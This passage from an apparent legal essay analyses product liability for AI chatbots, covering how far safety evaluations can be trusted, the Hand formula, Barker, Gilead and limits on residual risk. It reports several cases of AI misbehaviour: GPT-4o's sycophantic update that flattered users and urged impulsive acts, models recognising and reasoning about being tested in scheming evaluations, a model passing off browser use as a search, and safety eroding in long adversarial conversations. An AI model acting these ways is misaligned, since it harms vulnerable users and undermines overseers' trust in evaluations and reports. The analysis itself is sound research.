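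GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure. Given its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent, it would have scored about 70 per cent if its errors had been scattered at random, but they were concentrated in a few prompts. The other leading models' errors were similarly concentrated. When one of the 12 best models failed at a task, it usually failed on exactly one of the four versions and solved the other three on every run. A tester who used only one of those three would have recorded no failures.

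These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered the original version of each task correctly only 90.8 per cent of the time. This is also not a safety test, and I would not expect the same figures in a test about self-harm.

 

A single good answer to a single wording is still thin evidence of reliability, whatever the subject.

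### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger or better-chosen sample does not help if nobody is measuring the harm. OpenAI documented an example after it released, and then withdrew, a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

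The update did well on OpenAI's existing measures. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, a trial on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch. These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI reported no failures in these safety tests.

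OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI released the model on the strength of its good quantitative results, despite the testers' unease.

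The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, published on 2 May, it called the launch "the wrong call".

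This update cannot by itself explain what happened to Adam Raine, because his months of conversations with GPT-4o began well before it. But it shows that a developer's evaluations can look good for a model that the developer considers unfit for use three days later. In a negligence case, the testers' doubts would count as evidence alongside the good results.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to stop a launch. That addresses a hazard the company now knows about, but it has also acknowledged that some "unknown unknowns" appear only when people use models in the full range of real situations.

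New tests keep finding problems in models that are already available. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, produced failure rates from 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. All seven models failed on the same three prompts, including one about grief after a model update and one about emotional dependency that discouraged outside help. Other evaluators might define an unacceptable answer differently, but that could not explain such a wide gap between models graded on the same prompts.

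### Long conversations

Some evidence now suggests that one-question tests, of the kind alleged in the Raine complaint, miss many unsafe answers. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which users say they intend to treat their own medical condition. Models gave unsafe answers to 26.4 per cent of the opening messages and 63.0 per cent of the second messages. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 61.4 per cent later turned unsafe.

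A buyer who compares only first answers can also choose the model that is less likely to stay safe. One model in the study gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini, 25.8 per cent against 33.8 per cent. But when its first answer was safe, it later gave an unsafe one 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Those conversations had only three user messages each, and an automated judge graded them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes longer conversations with three open-weight models. Their first answers were mostly safe, but as the simulated user kept pressing for harmful help, the share of safe answers fell as low as 15 per cent. A user who is trying to break a model's safeguards is different from a lonely teenager who talks to it every evening, and neither study followed anyone for months. Both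 studies do show that a model's safety on the first message is a poor predictor of its safety later in the conversation.

### The finished product and later changes

Developers often test a model version on its own, but the public uses a product that adds a system prompt, filters, memory and tools. These additions can greatly change how the model performs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models answering medical questions in six set-ups. Supplying clean evidence with the question cut the average rate of high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent. Several questions still had high-risk error rates above 60 per cent when averaged across all the set-ups.

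A product can be safer or more dangerous than the model inside it. In *Garcia*, the claimant sued both the app's maker and the alleged supplier of its underlying model. In a case like that, a good evaluation score for the model alone would be weak evidence of the safety of an app that gave it a persona and a memory. Harm caused by the app also would not prove that the supplier's model was defective.

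The product also changes after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Williams and colleagues tracked various kinds of misbehaviour and found that the rate of a typical kind varied more while a single model was on the market than between one model and its successor. They caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may account for part of this, but users would experience those changes too. A test result from release day may not describe the product someone used six months later.

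### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car bumper, a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested. If it behaves better as a result, its score will overstate how safely it behaves with users. Adding more test cases with the same clues would not remove this bias.

Evaluations often contain obvious clues that they are tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular kind of file seemed to reveal which records were tests.

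A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or change its behaviour because of it. The researchers therefore also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In evaluations designed to detect scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own aims, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. A monitor judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in these evaluations than in realistic simulations. These findings do not show how much worse the model would have behaved if it had not noticed it was being tested, which a court would want to know.

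### What makes an evaluation informative

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The European AI Office held workshops on the related legal problem of how much testing a regulator may demand. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, which means that they must be suitable for their purpose, be no more burdensome than necessary, and not impose burdens that clearly outweigh their benefits.

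Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out what came of the workshops, writing in a personal capacity. They propose four criteria for judging whether an evaluation is informative enough to be suitable:

- It is realistic, reflecting the conditions of actual use.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, which a test that every model aces is not.
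- It is specific to the risk under assessment.
- It is rigorous by the standards of measurement science.

By these criteria, the testing described in the Raine complaint looks weak. A single question does not realistically represent a months-long relationship, and perfect scores may mean the test was too easy to distinguish a safe model from a slightly unsafe one. GPT-4o's evaluations in April 2025 were not specific enough, since none of the release tests tracked sycophancy.

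Mougan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between information and cost with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to be dangerous in the real world, but success is only a weak sign of danger. The reverse holds for tests of how a model treats vulnerable users, where a bad answer to an easy question is alarming but a good one is only mildly reassuring.

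They suggest that regulators could start with cheap tests and require more realistic ones if the early results are unclear or worrying. This is sensible, but it means that even under a well-designed legal regime, regulators will deliberately leave some risks unmeasured. A regulator required to act proportionately could hardly demand 60 million trials for every conceivable harm. A developer might therefore pass every evaluation the regulator could lawfully require and still sell a model with a serious flaw.

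### What evaluations do catch

Testing is still useful. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of two evaluations, so users never encountered whatever harm that model would have done. Developers can also learn more from a test than whether the model passed. The rule of three uses only the number of failures, but a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 500 attempts is a warning even if the first answer was safe.

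Jones and colleagues turned that idea into a forecasting method. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, measure how quickly the risk rises among the worst queries, and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send.

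OpenAI has tried to make that assumption more realistic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, stripping out identifying details, and replacing the old model's last reply with one written by the new model. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Its forecasts of how often a given kind of misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Where rates changed substantially, the forecasts predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the challenging prompts. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

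OpenAI established only in hindsight that the method would also have revealed a new problem before GPT-5.1 came out. That model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The example suggests that testers can find problems they don't already know to look for.

Rare harms remain difficult to measure. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Some forecasts were also badly wrong. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator 21 times as often as they had predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough.

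A good evaluation record is therefore fair evidence that a developer has dealt with common, known hazards, but much weaker evidence about rare or unmeasured ones. Outsiders are poorly placed to gather the missing evidence because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private, so the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. When OpenAI's researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

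## The risk-utility test applied to an AI model

Under the risk-utility test, jurors need to know how often a model injures people, how many of those injuries a different design would have prevented, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the model. Even a perfect estimate of the injury rate would therefore not settle whether the design is defective. A model that injures one user in a hundred million may be defective if its developer passed up a cheap fix, even though a model that injures one in a million may be lawful if nobody could have made it safer at a sensible price.

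### The Hand formula, Wade's factors and section 2(b)

The reasoning comes from negligence law, and its best-known statement is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). On this formula, an owner is careless to omit a precaution when B < P × L. If spending $100 would remove a 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000, the expected saving is $500 and the owner should spend the money.

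Few precautions remove a risk entirely. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the comparison becomes B < (P₀ − P₁) × L. Most arguments about a product's design concern one of these four quantities.

In 1973 the legal scholar John Wade proposed a longer list of considerations for deciding whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, and many courts took it up:

- how useful the product is to its user and to the public
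- how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product useless or too expensive
- whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
- whether users would know of the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings
- whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or through insurance.

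Most of these are Hand's variables in more detail. The two about users matter a lot for chatbots, because a person whom a chatbot has helped convince of a delusion is in a poor position to notice the danger or guard against it. The last has no counterpart in Hand's formula and goes back to Justice Traynor's argument about insurance.

Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) is narrower. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the section, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they were putting Hand's formula into plain words. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They add in a footnote that they did not want to be remembered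 for trying to end strict products liability.

How many courts follow section 2(b) depends on whether one counts formal adoptions or looks at which claims reach a jury. Sharkey finds that few courts formally adopted the requirement of an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson examined which claims reached a jury and concluded that in the great majority of states a claimant needs plausible evidence of an alternative, whatever judges say in their opinions. For example, Connecticut's highest court rejected a draft of the section in 1997, but they found no reported case there in which an ordinary design claim had reached a jury without such evidence. They were defending their own work, and their survey is now 17 years old. Even so, a claimant suing over an AI model would be unwise to go to court without a safer design to propose.

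### California's reversed burden

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a case about a man hurt while operating a loader, the California Supreme Court set out the two tests for defective design that the state still uses. *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), the same court's decision about HIV drugs, treats *Barker* as settled law for products other than prescription drugs.

*Barker* also established that, under the risk-benefit test, the burden of proof moves to the maker once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. The court reasoned that evidence about the feasibility and cost of other designs is mostly technical and held by the maker.

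The shift in the burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. If nobody can say how many harmless conversations a proposed filter would have blocked, the claimant probably loses under section 2(b) for not showing that the filter was a reasonable alternative, while in California the developer could lose for not showing that it would have blocked too many. Chatbot developers hold the conversation logs and can run the old and new designs side by side, so *Barker*'s reasoning seems to fit them at least as well as it fitted loader manufacturers.

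### Comparing one design with another

Twerski and Henderson distinguish a marginal comparison from an aggregate one. In a marginal comparison, jurors decide whether the maker should have sold a safer version of the same kind of product. In an aggregate comparison, they would decide whether that whole kind of product does more harm than good. American courts use the first and have consistently refused the second, reasoning that legislatures should decide whether to ban a category of goods. Alcoholic drinks, for example, injure many people, but removing the alcohol would leave nothing buyers want.

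In a chatbot case, the risk-utility test compares the model with a safer version of it, which limits the arguments available to both sides. A developer's evidence that its model has helped students, programmers and lonely people is irrelevant if the safer version would have helped them just as much. A claimant likewise gains nothing by persuading the jury that the world would be better off without chatbots.

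It can be hard to decide whether a change produces a safer version of a product or a different product. In 2008 a New York appeals court rejected a claim that a tobacco company should have sold "light" cigarettes instead of regular ones. The court held that light cigarettes were no substitute for regular ones, so imposing liability would have meant treating all regular cigarettes as defective. The maker of a companion app could similarly argue that its users want a character who seems human, and that a flat, impersonal chatbot would be a different product.

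I think the argument works against only some proposed alternatives. Removing the characters from Character.AI would abolish the product, but it would survive a rule that characters must not insist they are real people, or that they must drop their role when a user talks about suicide. Claimants therefore have good reason to propose the narrowest change that would have prevented the injury.

### What can serve as a safer design

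A developer can make a chatbot safer in several ways. Further safety training changes the model's weights and therefore its responses. A filter is a separate program that checks what users write or what the model replies, and blocks some of it. A crisis protocol checks for signs that a user is in danger and, if it finds them, interrupts the conversation, perhaps by showing a helpline number or alerting a person. Age limits keep children out or give them a more restricted version. Restricted access reserves a risky capability for users the developer has vetted. The developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model.

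When several companies are involved, it matters which of them could have made the design safer. Only a company with the model's weights can retrain it, but a company that builds an app on the model can usually add a filter or check users' ages. If only the app's maker could have adopted an alternative design, that alternative is weak evidence that the supplier's model was defective.

The most persuasive proof that an alternative was feasible is that someone was already using it. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the alternative was the version it had been running a few days earlier. A competitor's model can also show that an alternative was feasible. For example, the wide gap between models on the child-safety benchmark CAREBench suggests that the worst of them could have done better. A claimant would still have to show that the safest model was also useful, because a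 model could pass most safety tests by refusing every question from a child.

Jurors in California also consider whether the safer design was feasible when the product was made, and Twerski and Henderson report that most American courts do not hold sellers to knowledge that became available only after the sale. A car leaves the factory once, but a developer runs a chatbot on its own computers and may update it every few months, so a claimant can plausibly argue that the relevant date is when the developer supplied the version that did the harm. A safeguard that nobody had invented when the chatbot first came out might have been routine by that date.

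A change that prevents one injury can also cause others. Twerski and Henderson discuss *Mikolajczyk v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 2008 case in which a drunk driver hit the back of a Ford Escort at high speed. The Escort driver's seat gave way, and he was thrown backwards and fatally injured. His widow said the seat should have been more rigid. Ford's experts replied that a yielding seat might be safer for other people in other crashes, and that this one may have spared the passenger in the back from worse injury. The Illinois Supreme Court held that, where either side offers evidence of a design's risks and benefits, jurors should weigh them all together, with consumers' expectations as one factor. The Restatement's commentary similarly rejects an alternative design that would have saved the claimant but introduced equal or greater dangers for others.

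AI safeguards involve many trade-offs between preventing harm and keeping the model useful. A protocol that ends the conversation whenever suicide comes up may stop a chatbot from encouraging one user but cut off another who is grieving for a friend. A filter on drug doses obstructs someone planning an overdose, but also a carer checking that a dose is safe. In Ramakrishnan's example, training an openly published model so that nobody can use it to start a pandemic would also make it less useful for legitimate biological research. A developer can reasonably cite such trade-offs to defend omitting a safeguard if it has measured the harm on both sides, but without measurements any company could make the same argument about any safeguard.

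### A worked example

Suppose that a chatbot handles a billion conversations and contributes to 50 serious injuries each month. A proposed safeguard would prevent 30 of those injuries, but it would cost $20 million a month to run and would wrongly refuse some harmless conversations. Suppose also that each injury counts as a $10 million loss and each conversation lost to a wrongful refusal as a $5 loss. All of these figures are invented.

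The safeguard prevents $300 million in injuries a month (30 × $10 million). Whether the developer should have installed it depends on how often it interferes with legitimate use.

| Monthly figures | 0.2% wrongly refused | 6% wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations lost | 2 million | 60 million |
| Value of those conversations | $10 million | $300 million |
| Running cost | $20 million | $20 million |
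| Total cost of the safeguard | $30 million | $320 million |
| Value of injuries prevented | $300 million | $300 million |

At a refusal rate of 0.2 per cent, the safeguard saves ten times what it costs, and a chatbot without it is probably defective. The safeguard's costs equal its savings at 5.6 per cent, or 56 million refusals. At 6 per cent it costs slightly more than it saves, so the same chatbot, with the same 50 injuries, is probably not defective on this ground.

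An aggregate comparison would give a different answer. If every conversation is worth $5, the chatbot produces $5 billion of value a month and $500 million of injury. Its total value would exceed the total injury with or without the safeguard, so the developer would never have to install one. Under the marginal comparison, the developer is accountable for the 30 injuries it could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

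The safeguard could not have helped the people who suffered the other 20 injuries. They have no claim based on its absence, because a claimant has to show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced their own injury. They would need to propose a different safeguard or bring a different kind of claim.

The answer also depends on values that nobody can look up. If a refused conversation is worth $1 rather than $5, the safeguard costs only $80 million at the 6 per cent rate and is well worth having. Many refused users would rephrase the question or search the web, which suggests a low figure, but someone who urgently needs medical information might lose far more than $5. Jurors do not do this arithmetic. California's instruction gives them a list of considerations but no formula, and they may give a death more weight than any sum an economist would propose.

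### A passed evaluation in the formula

Passing safety evaluations is relevant only as evidence about P, the probability of harm, including what the developer could have known about P when it released the model. The example has no separate entry for a pass because it neither adds to the cost of the safeguard nor reduces the loss when someone is hurt.

The probability of injury, P, can easily change the result. Suppose the safeguard prevents 60 per cent of injuries, however many occur. If the chatbot causes 500 injuries a month, the safeguard saves $3 billion and is worth installing at either refusal rate. If it causes five, the safeguard saves $30 million, which only equals its cost at the lower refusal rate. An evaluation that could distinguish these situations would be very valuable to a jury, but a perfect score in 3,000 test conversations is compatible with both injury figures.

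Another weakness of a pass as evidence is that it covers only one design, while jurors have to compare two. If a model fails one test in a thousand and the developer could cheaply have reduced that to one in ten thousand, the original may be defective even though both versions meet a standard of one in a hundred. The most useful evaluation would run both designs on the same realistic conversations and count each design's dangerous answers and wrongful refusals. A developer that did this and found that the safeguard blocked 6 per cent of harmless conversations would have a much better defence than one that could show only that its model had passed.

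However, developers have a reason not to investigate their products' risks. Ramakrishnan warns that doing so may create evidence for future claimants that the product can cause the harm and that the company knew. A comparison that favoured a safeguard would come close to proving the case against a developer that had omitted it. *Barker* offsets this incentive a little, because a developer that has measured nothing may be unable to meet its burden of proof.

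### Products with no safer version

Section 2(b) seems not to cover a very dangerous product that nobody could have made safer. According to comment e in the section's commentary, however, a court might find some designs so "manifestly unreasonable" that a claimant need not propose an alternative. The product must be highly dangerous and have very little social value. The Restatement's example is a novelty cigar that explodes and sets fire to a man's beard.

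Twerski and Henderson included the comment under pressure from colleagues, hoping to keep the idea within narrow limits. They report that, as of 2009, no court had used it to impose liability. An Iowa court had refused to apply it to a trampoline. A dissenting federal judge had argued for applying it to Black Talon bullets, which were designed to open into sharp claws on impact.

A general-purpose model would almost certainly fall outside the exception because it has too many legitimate uses. An app whose only function was to produce sexual images of real people without their consent would be a more plausible candidate. Some models fall in between, with great value and one catastrophic capability that no known safeguard can contain. Comment e offers little help with those, since a court would have to find that the model's social value was low. This leaves open whether risk-utility reasoning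 can limit such a risk in some other way.

### *Gilead* and the safer model a developer holds back

A developer may have a safer model finished or nearly finished and keep selling the old one. On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled on a similar complaint about medicines. Gilead Sciences sold an HIV drug called TDF, which patients blamed for damage to their kidneys, bones and teeth. The company had also been developing a related drug, TAF. It stopped that work in 2004, resumed it in 2010 and brought TAF to market in 2015. The patients alleged that Gilead already knew TAF was safer and, to protect its profits, had delayed it until the patent on TDF was about to expire. Gilead denied both allegations.

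The patients argued that Gilead was negligent in not offering the better drug sooner. They did not claim that TDF was defective. The court rejected the claim and ordered judgment for the company. Groban, writing for five of the seven justices, held that a drug manufacturer owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to commercialise an allegedly safer one.

Much of the reasoning concerns how little Gilead could have known in 2004, when its only human comparison of the two drugs had lasted 14 days and involved 30 people. Groban explains that drugs that look promising at that stage often disappoint in larger trials, that regulators may then refuse approval, and that doctors may still prefer the old drug for some patients. The link between the delay and any particular injury was therefore too remote. The duty would also have been expensive, since Gilead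 had estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million. And it might have discouraged companies from investigating alternatives at all, since they could be sued for abandoning a promising one.

Justice Kelli Evans dissented. She argued that a jury should decide what Gilead knew, and that the majority had given drug companies "sweeping immunity" for their development decisions, however unreasonable.

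For an AI developer, the most important fact about *Gilead* is that the patients conceded the drug was sound. Someone injured by a chatbot would have no reason to make that concession. They would say the chatbot was defective and offer the safer model as proof that a better design was available. The decision leaves that route open, because Groban says patients may still try to show negligent design by pointing to an available alternative whose benefits outweighed the burden of adopting it. A chatbot claimant might have a stronger case than those patients, because California exempts only prescription drugs from strict liability for design, and the reversed burden in *Barker* would apply if the court accepted that the model was a product.

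The developer's best reply would be that the unreleased model is a different product, as TAF was a different drug. That argument is less convincing for software, because ChatGPT users open the same app after OpenAI has changed the model behind it, and many would not notice the change.

*Gilead* would matter more if the claimant failed to prove a defect, or argued only that the developer should have released the safer model earlier. The court expressly left open whether manufacturers outside the pharmaceutical industry have such a duty, though it worried about carmakers being sued for not introducing automatic braking sooner. It also stressed that the patients wanted more than a duty to market a safer drug that was already developed and approved. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, claimants are most likely to test the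 ruling's limits where the alternative was already finished or approved. The firm, which represented industry groups supporting Gilead, expects such claims to do badly anyway, because most of the court's objections do not depend on how far along the alternative was.

If a developer has fully trained and tested a safer model but withholds it because it costs more to run or because users spend less time with it, very little of the chain of uncertain events in *Gilead* remains. The developer does not need years of clinical trials, no doctor has to prescribe the model, and neither California's law on frontier models nor New York's requires official approval before release. The developer could move every user to the safer model in a day. A court that took *Gilead*'s reasons seriously could well decide that they do not apply here.

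An experimental model that has done well on a few hundred test questions is much more like TAF in 2004. Its developer could fairly say that nobody yet knew whether it was safer. But this argument weakens the developer's case if it also relies on having passed its own evaluations. If a few hundred or a few thousand test conversations are too few to show that the unreleased model was safer, a similar number would also be too few to establish the released model's safety.

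### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, which most scholars who have written about AI liability want to replace with something stricter. He points to gaps in product liability where a developer never sells its model, and argues that even when the risk-utility test applies, it leads jurors to focus on the wrong things.

Part of his objection is that training a model differs from designing a machine. Developers find a model's weights through a long automated search, and they may not know what tendencies have emerged until they test for them. Suppose a developer gave its model faultless instructions but tested it too little and released it with a dangerous tendency. The natural complaint is about the testing, and asking jurors to weigh the cost of "an alternative design" addresses that complaint indirectly at best.

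Some precautions are not part of the product. A developer might have software that flags suspicious use of its model and employees who review what it flags. If the employees are careless and a user carries out a cyberattack, it is hard to say that the model should have been designed differently. How much human review is reasonable also depends on how good the software is. In a negligence claim, jurors can assess the software and the employees' review together, whereas a design claim separates them.

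Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability developed to protect consumers and still tends to favour their point of view, although many of the people AI could injure will never have used it. He cites a case in which a bomber made a weapon from fertiliser. A federal appeal court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer because nobody could show that the fertiliser was more dangerous than a farmer would expect, and it did not consider the victims' expectations. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a court that reasoned this way would ask whether the model was more dangerous than that person would expect.

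His other main argument is that negligence takes account of benefits that the developer does not receive. Suppose, in the worked example, that the developer earns only 10 cents from a conversation that users value at $5, and must pay for every injury regardless of fault. At a 6 per cent refusal rate, the safeguard would cost the developer $26 million ($20 million to run it and $6 million in lost income) and save it $300 million in damages. The developer would install the safeguard, even though the total cost, including what users lose, would be $320 million. Jurors applying Hand's formula would count users' losses and reach the opposite answer. But this is an argument against full strict liability, and it has much less force against the risk-utility test, under which jurors also count lost usefulness.

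Negligence may also work better when a model has no safer version. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that negligence fails in this case because no court can identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took that approach to medicines in 2014, holding that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Under section 2(b), the same claim would probably fail because there is no alternative design.

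He acknowledges that negligence also has weaknesses. It usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, and proving what went wrong inside a company is expensive. He proposes that courts extend the duty of care to some of those harms and let a jury infer carelessness from a flagrant malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide. No court is bound to accept these proposals.

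His criticisms seem strongest for misuse by third parties, where monitoring and access control matter most. They are weaker for the current chatbot suits, in which families are challenging design choices such as lasting memory and a human-like manner. Jurors can compare a chatbot with those features to one without them.

*Gilead* also complicates his approach in California. Groban describes it as settled that a claim of negligent design, manufacture or labelling requires proof of a defective product, and expresses "substantial doubt" that a drug company can be liable without one. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, who agreed only with the result, would have required a defect in every negligence claim against a manufacturer over the use of its product. If a Californian court rules that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could therefore argue that even the families' negligence claims require proof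 of a defect, not just of careless testing or monitoring. If the court rules that it is a service, the families lose the reversed burden of proof in *Barker* but can argue carelessness in general, as the successful claimant in *K.G.M. v. Meta* did.

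## Whether risk-utility reasoning can set a limit on residual risk

Jurors look back at one injury and decide whether the developer should have done something differently. Before releasing a model, a developer must decide whether its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, is low enough. A regulator writing a rule for every developer faces the same question. The risk-utility test answers only part of it, because the test sets no limit on how dangerous the safest available version of a model may be.

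### Three rules for acceptable risk

The simplest rule is marginal cost-benefit analysis, which is the Hand formula applied in advance. The developer keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Under this rule, any remaining risk is acceptable, whether it amounts to one death in a century or a thousand a year.

British safety law is stricter than marginal cost-benefit analysis. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call this reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the worked example, one safeguard cost $320 million a month and prevented $300 million of injuries. A developer could omit it under marginal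 cost-benefit analysis but would have to install it under ALARP, because a cost 7 per cent above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

A fixed ceiling forbids any risk above a certain level, however large the benefits. Ramakrishnan cites an English example, *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid thought that if a club could not play there without substantial risk to people outside, it should not play there at all. The club won only because balls rarely left the ground. Similarly, under the Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), written for officials who approve self-driving vehicles, either the severity of a hazard or its likelihood can make a risk unacceptable.

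Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, combines a ceiling on risk with a duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under its guidance, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk to the ALARP standard.

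Without a ceiling on residual risk, both marginal cost-benefit analysis and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") permit a very dangerous product if nobody knows how to make it safer. A ceiling would rule out such a product, but somebody has to choose the number, and one set too low could block a product that saves many lives.

### How medical-device makers decide

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, draws on all three ideas. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists the ways the pump could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. If a risk exceeds the criteria, the maker must try to reduce it, first through a safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training.

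The maker may accept a risk that still exceeds the criteria if no further reduction is practicable and it finds that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. It must also assess all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information once patients are using the pump.

The standard sets no strictly fixed limit on residual risk, because the manufacturer chooses the limit and sufficient benefits can justify exceeding it. This is tolerable because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration review many higher-risk devices before sale and can disagree with the manufacturer's judgement.

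An AI developer could usefully copy the order of precautions, which would put a notice that "the model can make mistakes" last. Weighing benefits against risks would be harder. An insulin pump has one intended use, so its maker can compare the danger of an overdose with the value of controlling diabetes. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its help with programming does not compensate someone harmed by its medical advice.

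### Acceptance criteria in developers' frameworks

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, like the one GPT-6 Astra reached, that trigger extra safeguards. The policies are much vaguer about how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. Anthropic's policy aimed to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI's required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but neither phrase gives a maximum probability.

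To measure risk, xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because the science was still changing. Meta came closest to setting a limit on residual risk, promising to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

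Like ISO 14971, these policies let the company write its own criteria. But ISO 14971 requires a medical-device maker to estimate the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what the model can do. Developers have good reason to start with capability, because they can test it directly. However, an outsider cannot check whether a company has "sufficiently" reduced a risk if the company never says what would be insufficient.

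### Geistfeld's proposal for self-driving cars

Lawyers have come closest to a numerical limit on residual risk with self-driving cars. In 2017 the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed that a manufacturer would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe driving system if testing before sale showed its fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Someone injured in a later crash could not win by arguing that better programming would have avoided it.

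*Where Tech Meets Tort* (2023), a law journal article that broadly supports the proposal, explains how it would work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, would decide how many miles a manufacturer must test and in what conditions. Manufacturers would have to send out software updates when new dangers appeared, warn buyers that even a properly working car might crash, and tell them the annual cost of insuring it, which summarises the risk in a single figure. They would remain liable for broken hardware, programming errors, designs that favour the car's owner over bystanders and, with some qualifications, hacking.

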